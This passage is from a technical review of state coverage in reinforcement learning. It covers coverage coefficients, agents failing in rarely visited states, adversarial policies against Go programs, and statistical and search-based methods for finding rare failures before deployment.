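Poor data from the dock matter little for a policy that rarely enters it. But Ψ takes the maximum over policies, so the policy that spends most of its time in the dock determines the score. With ε = 0.01, that score is close to 100, the worst possible value, so an agent that minimises Ψ has a strong reason to explore the dock.

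L1-coverage has its own change-of-distribution bound. If the error e is never above B, then for every policy π,

average of e under π ≤ 2 · √(Ψ(p) · average of e² under p) + Ψ(p) · ε · B.

In the earlier example, the error was 1 in the dock and 0 elsewhere. If we cared only about the policy that spends 1% of its steps there, Ψ would be about 11 for a very small ε, and the bound would be 2 · √(11 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.021. The policy's true average error is 0.01.

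Amortila and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable L1-coverage never exceeds the coverability coefficient, even though coverability allows any data distribution, including ones that no mixture of policies could produce. This guarantee doesn't extend to the largest ratio. In one of their examples, coverability is at most 2, but every mixture of the available policies leaves some ratio infinite.

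When the environment is known, the agent can build a good mixture one policy at a time. In each round, it trains a new policy with a reward that is higher for pairs the earlier policies rarely visited. If the robot uses equal shares of its 400 pairs as a guide, an unvisited pair earns 1/400, and a pair that nine earlier policies were certain to visit earns a tenth of that. After 1/ε rounds, the mixture satisfies

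Ψ(p) ≤ 6 · C · log(2/ε),

where C is the concentrability coefficient of the guide, here at most 400. Since Ψ can never exceed 1/ε, this guarantee tells us something about the robot only after about 26,000 rounds, far more than a building of 100 cells should need.

The guarantees for unknown environments are even looser. One algorithm repeatedly estimates a model of the environment, finds a mixture that covers the model, and uses it to collect more data. The bound on how many episodes it needs grows with H⁸, which is about 4 × 10¹³ for episodes of 50 moves. The bound also assumes that the candidate models include the true one. Amortila and colleagues expect that better analysis could reduce these numbers.

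The method worked much better in practice than the bounds suggest, at least on a small problem. The researchers tested the version for known environments on Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task like the one described earlier. Over ten runs, it reached about twice as many states as either uniform exploration or a method that maximises entropy, although the entropy method's visits had higher entropy. Mountain Car has only two state variables, which the researchers divided into cells they could count, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with images.

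### Limits of the coefficients

The standard ratios treat each state-action pair as unrelated to the others. Concentrability is infinite if the data lack a single dock cell, even if the network generalises to it perfectly. Some coefficients account for generalisation by comparing errors directly. Xie and colleagues discuss one that measures how much larger the errors of functions in the class can be under a policy than under the data. It can be much smaller than concentrability, and a small value is enough for learning from fixed data. They show that the corresponding version of coverability isn't enough for efficient learning by interaction.

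*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies a similar idea to models of the environment. *Robust concentrability* uses the worst model that is plausible given the data. *Bayesian concentrability* averages over the plausible models, so it is never larger than the robust version. If every plausible model of the building agrees about the dock, both measures can be low without any data from there. The data can't rule out a serious error if buildings N and S are both plausible.

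Researchers can rarely calculate these coefficients for a real agent. Steier notes that C⋆ depends on the best policy, which is unknown. All-policy concentrability requires searching every policy for its most extreme ratio. With images as input, almost every observation is unique, so the shares in the data can't be estimated by counting. Researchers can rarely check Bellman completeness in advance either. Steier suggests substitutes such as estimated ratios and effective sample sizes, but these can't show how an unvisited dock behaves.

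The coefficients also compare policies within one environment, but the robot's problem begins when a blocked corridor changes the environment. The basic bound still applies inside the dock, where the rules haven't changed. The dock's share of steps in deployment is normally 5 times its share of the training data, but 50,000 times if repairs divert the robot in every episode. Neither figure can be calculated from the training environment's coefficients, because both figures depend on how often corridors are blocked.

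Even a ratio of 1 would not guarantee an accurate prediction at the blockage. The training data may contain thousands of examples of the robot driving down that corridor, all of them successful. The network's prediction then has almost no error on the training data but is wrong in deployment, so multiplying the training error by the ratio no longer gives a valid bound on the deployment error.

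## Do agents fail in states they rarely saw in training?

Agents often fail in states that were rare in training, but some cope well with states they never visited, and others fail even though their training goals covered the whole environment. Showing that thin coverage causes failures requires changing what the agent sees in training while keeping everything else the same, which few studies do.

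### Experiments that vary exploration

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) provides the cleanest comparison. The agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid. Every training episode started in one corner, with the goal four moves away in an adjacent corner. At test time, the agent started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away. The move that reached the goal earned a reward of 2, and every other move earned −0.04. The best possible return was therefore 1.88 from the training start and 1.72 from the new one, while an agent that failed to reach the goal within the 250-move limit got −10.

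The researchers compared two exploration rules. One was ε-greedy. The other, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(log t / N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return, t is the number of moves so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and c is a constant. After 10,000 moves, the second term is about 0.1c for an action the agent has tried 1,000 times in that state and 3c for one it has tried once, so neglected actions become more attractive.

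Both agents soon learned the training task perfectly. From the new start, the UCB agent reliably took the best route, while the ε-greedy agent did worse on average and varied much more over 100 runs. The researchers tried ten settings for each rule and reported the one that did best at test time, so a badly chosen ε can't explain the difference.

Both agents stored a separate value for each cell and move, so what they learned in one cell could affect another only through the values of neighbouring cells. The ε-greedy agent's failures must therefore come from too little experience along the route from the new start. The new starting corner is like the delivery robot's loading dock, which the robot could have visited in training but had no need to. A neural network might have made up for the missing experience by generalising from other cells, or it might have done worse.

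Jiang and colleagues also developed an exploration method for neural networks. It improved results on Procgen, a collection of games, and Crafter, a single game, both of which test agents in unfamiliar environments. But as they point out, better exploration can also help an agent learn the training environments, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of coverage as the grid experiment does.

Witty and colleagues varied exploration in an agent that used a neural network to play Amidar. In this game, the player moves along a board of 88 line segments, scores the first time it crosses each one, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. The agent always started training episodes from the same position. In one example, the researchers started the game with one segment already filled in. This left the player at least as close to finishing the board, but the agent's score fell to about a tenth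 of what it had been.

They then tested five kinds of change. The agent did worst when they filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position. It mostly stood still, and often the game ended before it had crossed any segments. They trained a separate agent on each changed version to find out whether better play was possible.

| Change to the game | Score of an agent trained on that change, as a share of the original agent's normal score |
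|---|---|
| One segment added | 94% |
| Player starts elsewhere | 90% |
| Up to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy shifted along its path | 74% |
| Up to four enemies removed | 14% |

The original agent's two worst failures were therefore avoidable. A low score with enemies removed is harder to interpret, because even an agent trained for that version did badly.

Another agent made 50 random moves at the start of each training episode but otherwise trained in the same way. It scored almost twice as much as the original agent in all five changed versions and from positions that human players had reached. Random moves can't add a segment to the board or remove an enemy, so this agent hadn't visited the changed states either, and wider experience must have helped its network to generalise. But twice a very low score can still be low, and the agent came close to one trained on the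 change itself only in the version with the shifted enemy.

More practice at the standard game didn't have the same benefit. Agents whose training stopped early generalised slightly better than the fully trained agent. The original agent also consistently overestimated its future score in unfamiliar states, and the error was larger where it played worse, so its estimates gave no warning of failure.

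### Robots that have gone off course

Today's robot policies are much more capable than the Amidar agent, but they also do worse once something has gone wrong. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected simulated episodes in which a robot had made an error, such as losing its grip or knocking an object out of place. Three people marked the point after which the robot failed to recover. The simulator replayed the recorded actions up to that point, then gave the policy under test control and the full time limit to complete the original task. Each test therefore had an ordinary start and goal but an unusual state in between.

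The table shows success rates for six policies on LIBERO, one of the two simulation platforms.

| Policy | Training | Standard start | Deviated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Robot demonstrations, starting from a vision-language model | 85.2% | 37.8% |
| π0.5 | Varied robot data and web data, with prediction of subtasks | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Being-H0.5 | Human-centred data, for use on different robot bodies | 91.7% | 46.8% |
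| UnifoLM | Vision-language model with further training on robot data | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Video model, fine-tuned for robot control | 97.8% | 52.1% |
| Fast-WAM | Video prediction, without pretraining on robot data | 96.8% | 54.0% |

Models of this kind usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by trial and error, so the results are evidence about narrow training data in general and only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. They also don't show that rarity caused the failures, because the researchers did not measure how often similar situations appeared in the training data.

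Li and colleagues' choice of test states also affects the numbers. They kept only states from which four reference policies, all of them in the table, succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts, so a recovery rate of 64% applies to mishaps of intermediate difficulty. Of the 200 test states, 127 came from random disturbances to the robot's movements, 42 from the policies' own failures and 31 from mishaps that people set up.

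Even so, success from standard starts predicted recovery poorly. UnifoLM had the highest success rate from standard starts but recovered much less often than π0.5. Coping with an unusual start also seems to differ from coping with a mishap. In an earlier benchmark that changed the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions before the robot began, Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% and Fast-WAM 51.5%, but Fast-WAM did slightly better on recovery. The two benchmarks may have used different versions of these models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

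One experiment tested more directly whether experience of mishaps helps, by training a second controller, based on π0.5, on other policies' successful recoveries. This controller took over for 30 steps from the deviated state, then returned control to the original π0.5. Success rose from 64.4% to 71.2%. It was higher still, at 74.0%, when π0.5 started 30 steps earlier in the recorded episode, which suggests that much of the difficulty builds up as a mishap develops.

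### Habits that work only on the usual route

An agent can also fail in a familiar place if it has a goal it never had there in training. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the north corridor with parcels for the accounts office and the south corridor with parcels for the sales office, though each corridor leads to both offices. In training, a robot at the far end of the north corridor is always carrying a parcel for accounts, so its network can ignore the label there and the robot will still deliver correctly. If the network does ignore the label, a robot forced by a blockage to switch corridors will take its parcel to the wrong office.

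Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. The agent's own policy creates a correlation, here between the corridor and the label, which disappears when the agent leaves its usual route. Let Φ(s) be the features of state s that the network takes into account. Policy π confounds them if, for some state s and action a,

Rπ(Φ(s), a) ≠ Rπ(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the predictions of the next features differ in the same way. The left side is the reward in states with those features that the policy actually visits. The right side considers every state with those features, visited or not. If Φ(s) is only the robot's cell, turning towards accounts at the end of the north corridor always succeeds on the left side, but on the right side it depends on the parcel.

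Cell coverage can't reveal this problem, because the robot has visited every cell involved but has never been in the north corridor with a sales parcel.

The effect appeared in a small maze experiment. The agent saw a green or purple signal at the start and had to reach the exit of the same colour. It could remember the signal, but after it settled on one route for each colour, it could tell where to go from its location alone. At test time, a patch of ice pushed it from one route to the other. An agent trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's data, first improved in the icy maze and then got worse as it settled on its routes.

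DQN, the deep Q-network algorithm, learns from stored data. It still did as well as possible in the icy maze long after it had settled on its routes when it stored its last 100,000 moves, but its performance there declined when it stored only the last 10,000. Only the memory size differed, so this is good evidence that losing old data can cause the failure. Continuing to make 10% of moves at random prevented the decline even with the small memory.

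Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones helped in the icy maze, but random actions were not enough in a corridor environment. There, the agent had to fetch a key near one end and then open a door at the other. The test started the agent near the door without the key.

In a follow-up, *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how often an agent would have the key when it stood next to the door. If it chose the best action half the time, it would have the key in 83% of cases. If it chose the best action 90% of the time, it would have the key in 99.9% of cases, so it would almost never practise being there without it.

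Suau found that a detail of the training algorithm can offset this imbalance. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly can weight each action by its expected return, Q(s, a), or by its *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)),

where V(Φ(s)) is the average return in states that look the same to the network. For the agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time, moving towards the door gives these values:

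| Situation | Expected return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.994 |

Training on the expected return reinforces a habit every time it works but gives no signal when it fails, while training on the advantage barely reinforces the habit after routine successes and strongly discourages it after a rare failure.

Agents trained on advantages did well on and off their usual routes in all three test environments, while agents trained on expected returns did poorly off their usual routes. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes the effect. Suau suspects this is why PPO failed in the earlier study. However, in the coloured-signal maze, the agent trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes, so its better data may explain some of the improvement. Both studies used small environments built to expose the problem,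 so they don't show how common it is elsewhere.

### Go programs and deliberately unusual positions

In ordinary deployment, rare states turn up by chance, but an opponent in a game can look for them. KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, learns mainly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents an adversary trained specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the ring. It won even when KataGo used up to 10 million *visits*, or steps of search, per move.

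One of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's help. The attack also worked against five other strong programs, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. Even novices can easily learn to defend against the attack, so these losses count as failures that a better policy would avoid.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started a small share of the program's self-play games from positions typical of the attack, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Another repair, the researchers' own, alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the repaired programs.

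| Repaired program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds, against another adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level. More search can help. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that the adversary in the third row won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But more search doesn't stop every attack, as the final row shows.

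All four adversaries used variations of the ring. The differences look slight to a person, but a defence against one version didn't reliably work against the next. Another adversary used a different trick to beat the December 2023 program in 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently. The new program was also vulnerable, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a cause instead, because a program that meets only opponents like itself may see too little variety. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. The repairs show that a program may not learn the general idea of a dangerous pattern even when its training includes many examples.

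A recent anecdote suggests that the weakness persists, though it doesn't measure how well current programs defend themselves. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that top programs can now be beaten by "playing dumb", with messy moves that the program follows until it gets worn down.

### Wide coverage with poor results

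Success in Dash's grid experiments ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed. Training drew goals uniformly from all 64 cells, so no gap in the goal distribution explains this spread. When training chose goals near the edges more often, average success was about the same (0.46 instead of 0.44) and the range was wider.

The loops and dead ends in the learned policies show where the failures happen. Across five experimental settings, Dash examined 7,760 combinations of a trained policy and a goal:

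| Where the policy leads | Share of combinations | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly to the goal | 17% | 94% |
| Mostly to one trap | 54% | 7% |
| To several competing endpoints | 25% | 24% |
| Mixed cases | 4% | 55% |

One policy reached one goal from every starting cell but usually failed to reach a diagonally adjacent goal, because it got stuck in a trap elsewhere from most starting cells.

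Dash identified most of the bad goals with a simple check, which counted how many of the cells next to a goal led directly into it. In the main setting, a goal was flagged if half or fewer of those cells did. This rule caught 93% of the goals with a success rate below 25%, and 92% of the goals it flagged were in that group. The check doesn't show why training produced these failures.

One possible reason is that the agents trained too little. The goal distribution gave every cell a fair chance of being the goal, but each agent had only 500 episodes of at most 16 moves, so it could begin with at most 12% of the 4,032 pairs of start and goal. Longer training might have removed many of the traps.

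The choice of algorithm matters even when the data are identical. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, trained agents on fixed datasets from a simulated robot arm and hand. In one dataset, the robot pushed boxes only on the right side of a tabletop, and some tests took place on the left. The table shows average success on 9 tasks with familiar kinds of goals and 17 with unfamiliar ones.

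| Method | Familiar goals | Unfamiliar goals |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT(τ), the best version of the paper's method | 91.2% | 70.9% |
| WGCSL | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| GoFAR | 83.3% | 40.5% |
| CQL with relabelling | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| DDPG with relabelling | 44.6% | 23.7% |

Every method did worse on unfamiliar goals, but by very different amounts. WGCSL and GoFAR both imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem better. They were 5 percentage points apart on familiar goals and 22 apart on unfamiliar ones. GOAT builds on WGCSL by averaging several value networks and giving extra weight to situations where those networks disagree. In a lifting task whose data contained only low targets, GOAT(τ) succeeded at 78% of high targets, while plain imitation succeeded at 3%.

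Yang and colleagues also proved a bound on how far an agent can fall short of an expert in new situations. One of its terms measures the difference between the training and test distributions and reaches its maximum of 2 when they don't overlap. The bound is then at least 4R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. When rewards are never negative, no agent can fall short of the expert by more than R/(1 − γ), so the bound gives no guarantee for entirely new goals. The agents' success on these goals therefore depended on regularities that the bound doesn't account for.

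### Finding the cause of a failure

A failure in a rarely visited state can have several causes, and a low success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No policy could recover | People, other policies and specially trained agents all fail too | Robot with a dead battery |
| No data | The training record lacks the state, and adding visits solves the problem | ε-greedy agent on the 5-by-5 grid |
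| Forgotten data | An earlier version of the agent succeeded, or a larger memory prevents the failure | DQN with a small memory in the icy maze |
| Poor generalisation | The data contain closely related cases, or another algorithm succeeds with the same data | Repaired Go programs |

RoboRecover provides unusually good evidence on whether recovery was possible. At least one of the six policies succeeded at least once from every test state on RoboTwin, the second platform, and from all but one of the 200 on LIBERO. A human operator who took over in 50 of the LIBERO scenarios succeeded in 82%. The operator's failures don't prove that recovery was impossible in the remaining scenarios.

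The policies also tended to fail in different situations. On RoboTwin, each of four policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the mishaps taken from its own failed episodes, while the best alternative policy recovered from 58% to 70% of the same mishaps. Part of this gap comes from selection, since these mishaps were included because that policy had failed there. But another policy could recover from most of them, which shows that the situations themselves were not the main obstacle.

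Missing data and poor generalisation are harder to separate. An agent with no experience of a state can only succeed there by generalising, so if a better algorithm would have succeeded with the same data, the failure has both causes. In the two hypothetical buildings with opposite docks, however, no algorithm could have worked out which way to go without a visit. An agent may also fail because it is undertrained, meaning that it has relevant data but has not yet learned enough from them. This may have happened in Dash's experiments.

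For the delivery robot, an investigator could first check that a person can drive it out of the dock by remote control, then search the training record for episodes in which the robot was in the dock with an office as its goal, including goals added by relabelling. If there were none, the robot never had the data. If there were some from its first hours of training, the investigator could start saved versions of the policy in the dock. If an early version got out but later ones didn't, that would suggest forgetting. If none of them got out, the robot may have had too few visits to learn from, or its network may have failed to learn from the ones it had. Retraining with those visits replayed more often would help distinguish these two causes.

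## Can tests or coverage scores rule out rare failures?

An investigator who already knows about the loading dock can start the delivery robot there and watch what happens. Before deployment, testers may not know which situation to check. In that case, they can draw situations at random, search for ones that cause failures, or try to cover as many states as possible.

### What a clean test record shows

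If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 test episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. With 30,000 episodes and no failures, it is about 1 in 10,000. A single failure in n episodes raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

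The robot also fails for ordinary reasons, so its overall record always includes failures, but a tester can apply the rule to one serious kind of failure, such as falling off the loading ramp. If every diversion into the dock ends in a fall, the true probability of a fall is 1 in 10,000 per episode, and ruling out a rate that high takes 30,000 episodes without a fall.

Those 30,000 episodes would include about three visits to the dock. If the robot handled all three, the upper bound on its failure probability inside the dock would still be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 visits without a failure. That requires about 3 million ordinary episodes, or 300 episodes that start in the dock.

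Measuring a small failure probability p takes even more episodes than bounding it. After n episodes, the relative standard error of the observed failure rate is √((1 − p)/(n·p)), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p episodes, or a million for the dock.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that considers one crash worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving, and so should deploy its car only if the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the company would need to drive 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident of that. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the software changes.

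*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) names this problem. Most driving data contain almost no information about dangerous events, and the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as the events become rarer. The problem affects training as well as testing. If an agent improves until it fails a tenth as often, testers need ten times as many random episodes to find its next failure.

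### Finding failures with a predictor

Uesato and colleagues looked for a faster way to find failures than random testing. They trained five agents for each of two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid with 21 joint movements had to stay standing from a given starting pose, and a fall counted as a failure. In the other, a car had to drive round a track without hitting a wall.

The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after a training run of almost 300,000. A random test of 300,000 episodes would have about a 7% chance of finding no failures. Evaluations are usually much shorter than training, so most would suggest that the agent never falls.

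Their alternative was a *failure probability predictor*, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from a given start. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers used failures that earlier, weaker versions had already produced during training. They worked in three steps:

1. For each training episode, they recorded the start, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether it failed. They left out the beginning of training, when failures were very common.
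2. They trained the predictor to estimate the probability of failure from this information.
3. To find a failure of the final agent, they drew 10,000 starting poses at random (1,000 tracks for the car), ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until it failed.

The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as a median over the five agents with the range in brackets.

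| Method | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Starts that caused failures in training | No better than random | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

The method is fast because checking a pose with the predictor takes far less time than running an episode. In 33 episodes, it screens about 330,000 poses. When the researchers drew 100,000 poses for each episode, the median fell to 11 episodes. Random testing of the humanoid took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

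### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The method assumes that they do. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case where the failure probability splits into two factors,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where x is the start, θ describes the version of the agent, g measures how difficult the start is, and h measures how prone that version is to failure. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn g from about a hundredth as many episodes. An error in h doesn't matter for the search, which depends only on how the starts rank.

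The assumption that the factors separate neatly won't hold exactly in practice, but the results suggest it was good enough for these two tasks. The second row of the table shows how it can start to fail. One humanoid agent no longer fell from any of the starts that had made it fall in training, but still fell from others. The predictor did better because it could generalise to similar poses.

Forgetting is a more serious problem for the method. In de Bruin and colleagues' pendulum experiment, an agent forgot how to perform a swing it had mastered earlier. A predictor trained on earlier versions of the agent would have classed the affected states as safe.

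The predictor also uses only the conditions that the tester can set. When a blocked corridor diverts the robot, the start and goal are both ordinary, so no choice of start and goal would single out those episodes. The tester would need to think of blocked corridors and add them to the test conditions.

### Importance sampling

A search finds failures without showing how common they are. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues used *importance sampling*, which tests difficult situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in deployment and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimate is

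P̂ = (1/n) · Σ [p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)] · cₜ,

where cₜ is 1 if test episode t fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the episode's *weight*. The estimate is correct on average for any q, known as the *proposal*, that gives some probability to every situation in which a failure can occur.

Suppose the robot's tester starts half of 1,000 episodes in the dock. Diversions to the dock occur in 1 of every 10,000 deployment episodes, so each dock episode has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the robot fails in 200 of the 500 dock episodes and never elsewhere, the estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.0002/1,000, or 4 in 100,000. In an ordinary test of the same length, the robot would most likely never visit the dock.

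The best proposal is proportional to p(x) · √f(x), where f(x) is the true probability of failure from x. If two starts are equally common, but one always leads to failure and the other does so 1% of the time, the tester should therefore choose the first ten times as often. Uesato and colleagues used the predictor in place of f. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For the car, they needed 750 instead of 11,000.

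Estimating the humanoid's failure rate took far more episodes than finding one failure, partly because the tests must sample every important kind of failure. Suppose the robot also fails in a lift that it enters once in 10,000 deployment episodes, but the proposal distribution gives the lift a probability of only 1 in a million. A test of 1,000 episodes then has a 99.9% chance of missing the lift and reporting too low a failure probability. If the lift appears once, its weight of 100 adds 0.1 to the estimate, which is 1,000 times the lift's true contribution of 0.0001. These errors cancel out on average over many repeated tests, which is little help to someone who runs the test once.

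Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor missed no important failures. They could check that accuracy because they had also run 20 million ordinary episodes with the humanoid. A tester able to run that many episodes would hardly need importance sampling. They suggest running random tests alongside the new method, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and relying on the random tests if those find several failures.

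The method also helps choose between agents. When the researchers compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training, ordinary testing found no failure in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those versions. Using importance sampling, they chose a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version wasn't necessarily the safest.

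### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods are meant to keep the proposal from neglecting some failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) combines two distributions, one of which has heavy tails, so it gives more probability to extreme situations. On the test problems, this made estimates of very small failure probabilities more accurate and quicker to settle. The approach builds on the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the proposal step by step towards the failures. Uesato and colleagues had rejected the cross-entropy method for their agents because the only signal was whether an episode failed, not how close it came to failing.

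*SCARCE* (2026) learns a measure of closeness to failure from data. It builds on subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of episodes come within a metre of the ramp, 10% of those come within ten centimetres, and 10% of those end in a fall, the probability of a fall is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Someone normally has to choose the measure of closeness by hand, which is difficult when nobody knows what the failures look like. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a finite number of samples.

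He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, applied importance sampling to robots. Their proposal mixes a learned risk score r(s) with an equal chance for every scenario:

q(s) = (1 − ε) · r(s)/Σ r(s′) + ε/N,

where N is the number of candidate scenarios and ε is above zero. If all N scenarios are equally likely in deployment, no weight can exceed 1/ε. But when a test changes the conditions at every step, the weights for the steps multiply. Fifty steps with a modest weight of 1.2 each give a total of about 9,100.

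This kind of estimate put a simulated four-legged robot's failure rate at about 3.6 per 10,000 runs over varied terrain. Physical testing was much less precise. He and colleagues ran 50 trials in which a robot arm picked up a banana and put it down elsewhere, and estimated that the original policy failed 11% of the time. Because the weights were so unequal, the 50 trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Even 12 ordinary trials without a failure would leave an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate.

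Researchers also apply importance sampling to language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the same instability can occur there when the proposal distribution gives some failures too little probability.

### Search-based testing

Software engineers test an agent using a *test case*, which is a scenario for the agent to face, and a *test oracle*, which checks whether the agent handled it. In an example from *Gimitest* (2026), a spaceship starts at high altitude with little fuel, and the oracle checks that it lands without crashing or running out. *Search-based testing* uses an optimisation method to look for test cases that the agent is likely to fail.

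*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) tests agents with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters episodes and keeps those most likely to contain a failure. With the same number of episodes, it found 25% more failures than random testing in a pole-balancing task (2,861 against 2,291) and 11% more in a hill-climbing task. The experiment doesn't show how well the method finds failures that occur once in 100,000 episodes, because even random testing produced a failure in a third of the pole-balancing episodes and 13% of the hill-climbing ones.

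*Fuzzing* is a related technique that makes many small random changes to test cases. The fuzzer MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting states. It picks one, preferring those where a small change greatly affects the agent's reward, then alters it and runs the agent from it. The altered state joins the pool if the agent earns less reward than before or passes through an unfamiliar sequence of states. The second condition favours coverage, on the theory that new behaviour is more likely to include failures.

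If either kind of search finds no failures, the 3/n bound does not apply, because it requires situations drawn independently from the deployment distribution and a search is designed to select them differently. Ten thousand episodes without a failure may be more reassuring if they come from a good search than if they are random, but there is no general way to convert the search result into a failure probability.

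### Coverage criteria

Testers of ordinary software often measure what share of a program's code their tests have run. A neural network has no comparable lines of code, so researchers have proposed substitutes. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, survey 89 papers on the subject and describe several criteria for agents trained by reinforcement learning:

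- *State-boundary coverage* measures whether the tests reach the limits of the state space.
- *k-multisection state coverage* divides the state space into equal sections and measures the share that the tests enter.
- *State-action coverage* is the share of all possible state-action pairs that occur in the tests.
- *Optimised state coverage* divides up single state variables, pairs of variables or larger combinations, and measures the share of the resulting regions that the tests visit.
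- *Neuron coverage* ignores the environment and measures the share of the network's units that the tests activate.

The first two take the limits of the state space from the ranges that the agent explored in training. If the dock lies beyond the easternmost cell that the robot reached, it isn't part of the state space, and the tests can score 100% without it. If the dock lies between the usual routes, whether the score reveals the gap depends on which variables the tester combines. For example, if a dock cell is in row 3 and column 8, tests in other cells of that row and that column would cover both values separately, and only a criterion that considers row and column together would show that the dock cell was missed.

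A good policy can't reach 100% state-action coverage when it chooses its own moves, because it avoids bad actions. If the robot only ever uses two of the four moves in each of the 60 cells on its routes, it covers 120 of the building's 400 state-action pairs, or 30%, however long the test runs.

Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measures coverage of states with many variables by reducing them to two dimensions and counting occupied grid cells. The grid spans only the range of states already seen. In a pole-balancing task, choosing more varied starting states raised this score by 19.5% and the reward by 42.3%, but the study didn't measure failures.

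### Does coverage predict faults?

In an early study, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) examined five image classifiers on four sets of images. They grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault. The coverage criteria, which were based on the networks' internal activity, showed no correlation with the number of faults that a set of natural images revealed.

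A measure of the images' diversity did correlate with faults. It is the determinant of V·Vᵀ, where each row of the matrix V contains numbers describing one image's visual features. This determinant is the square of the volume that the rows span, so it is close to zero when two images are nearly alike.

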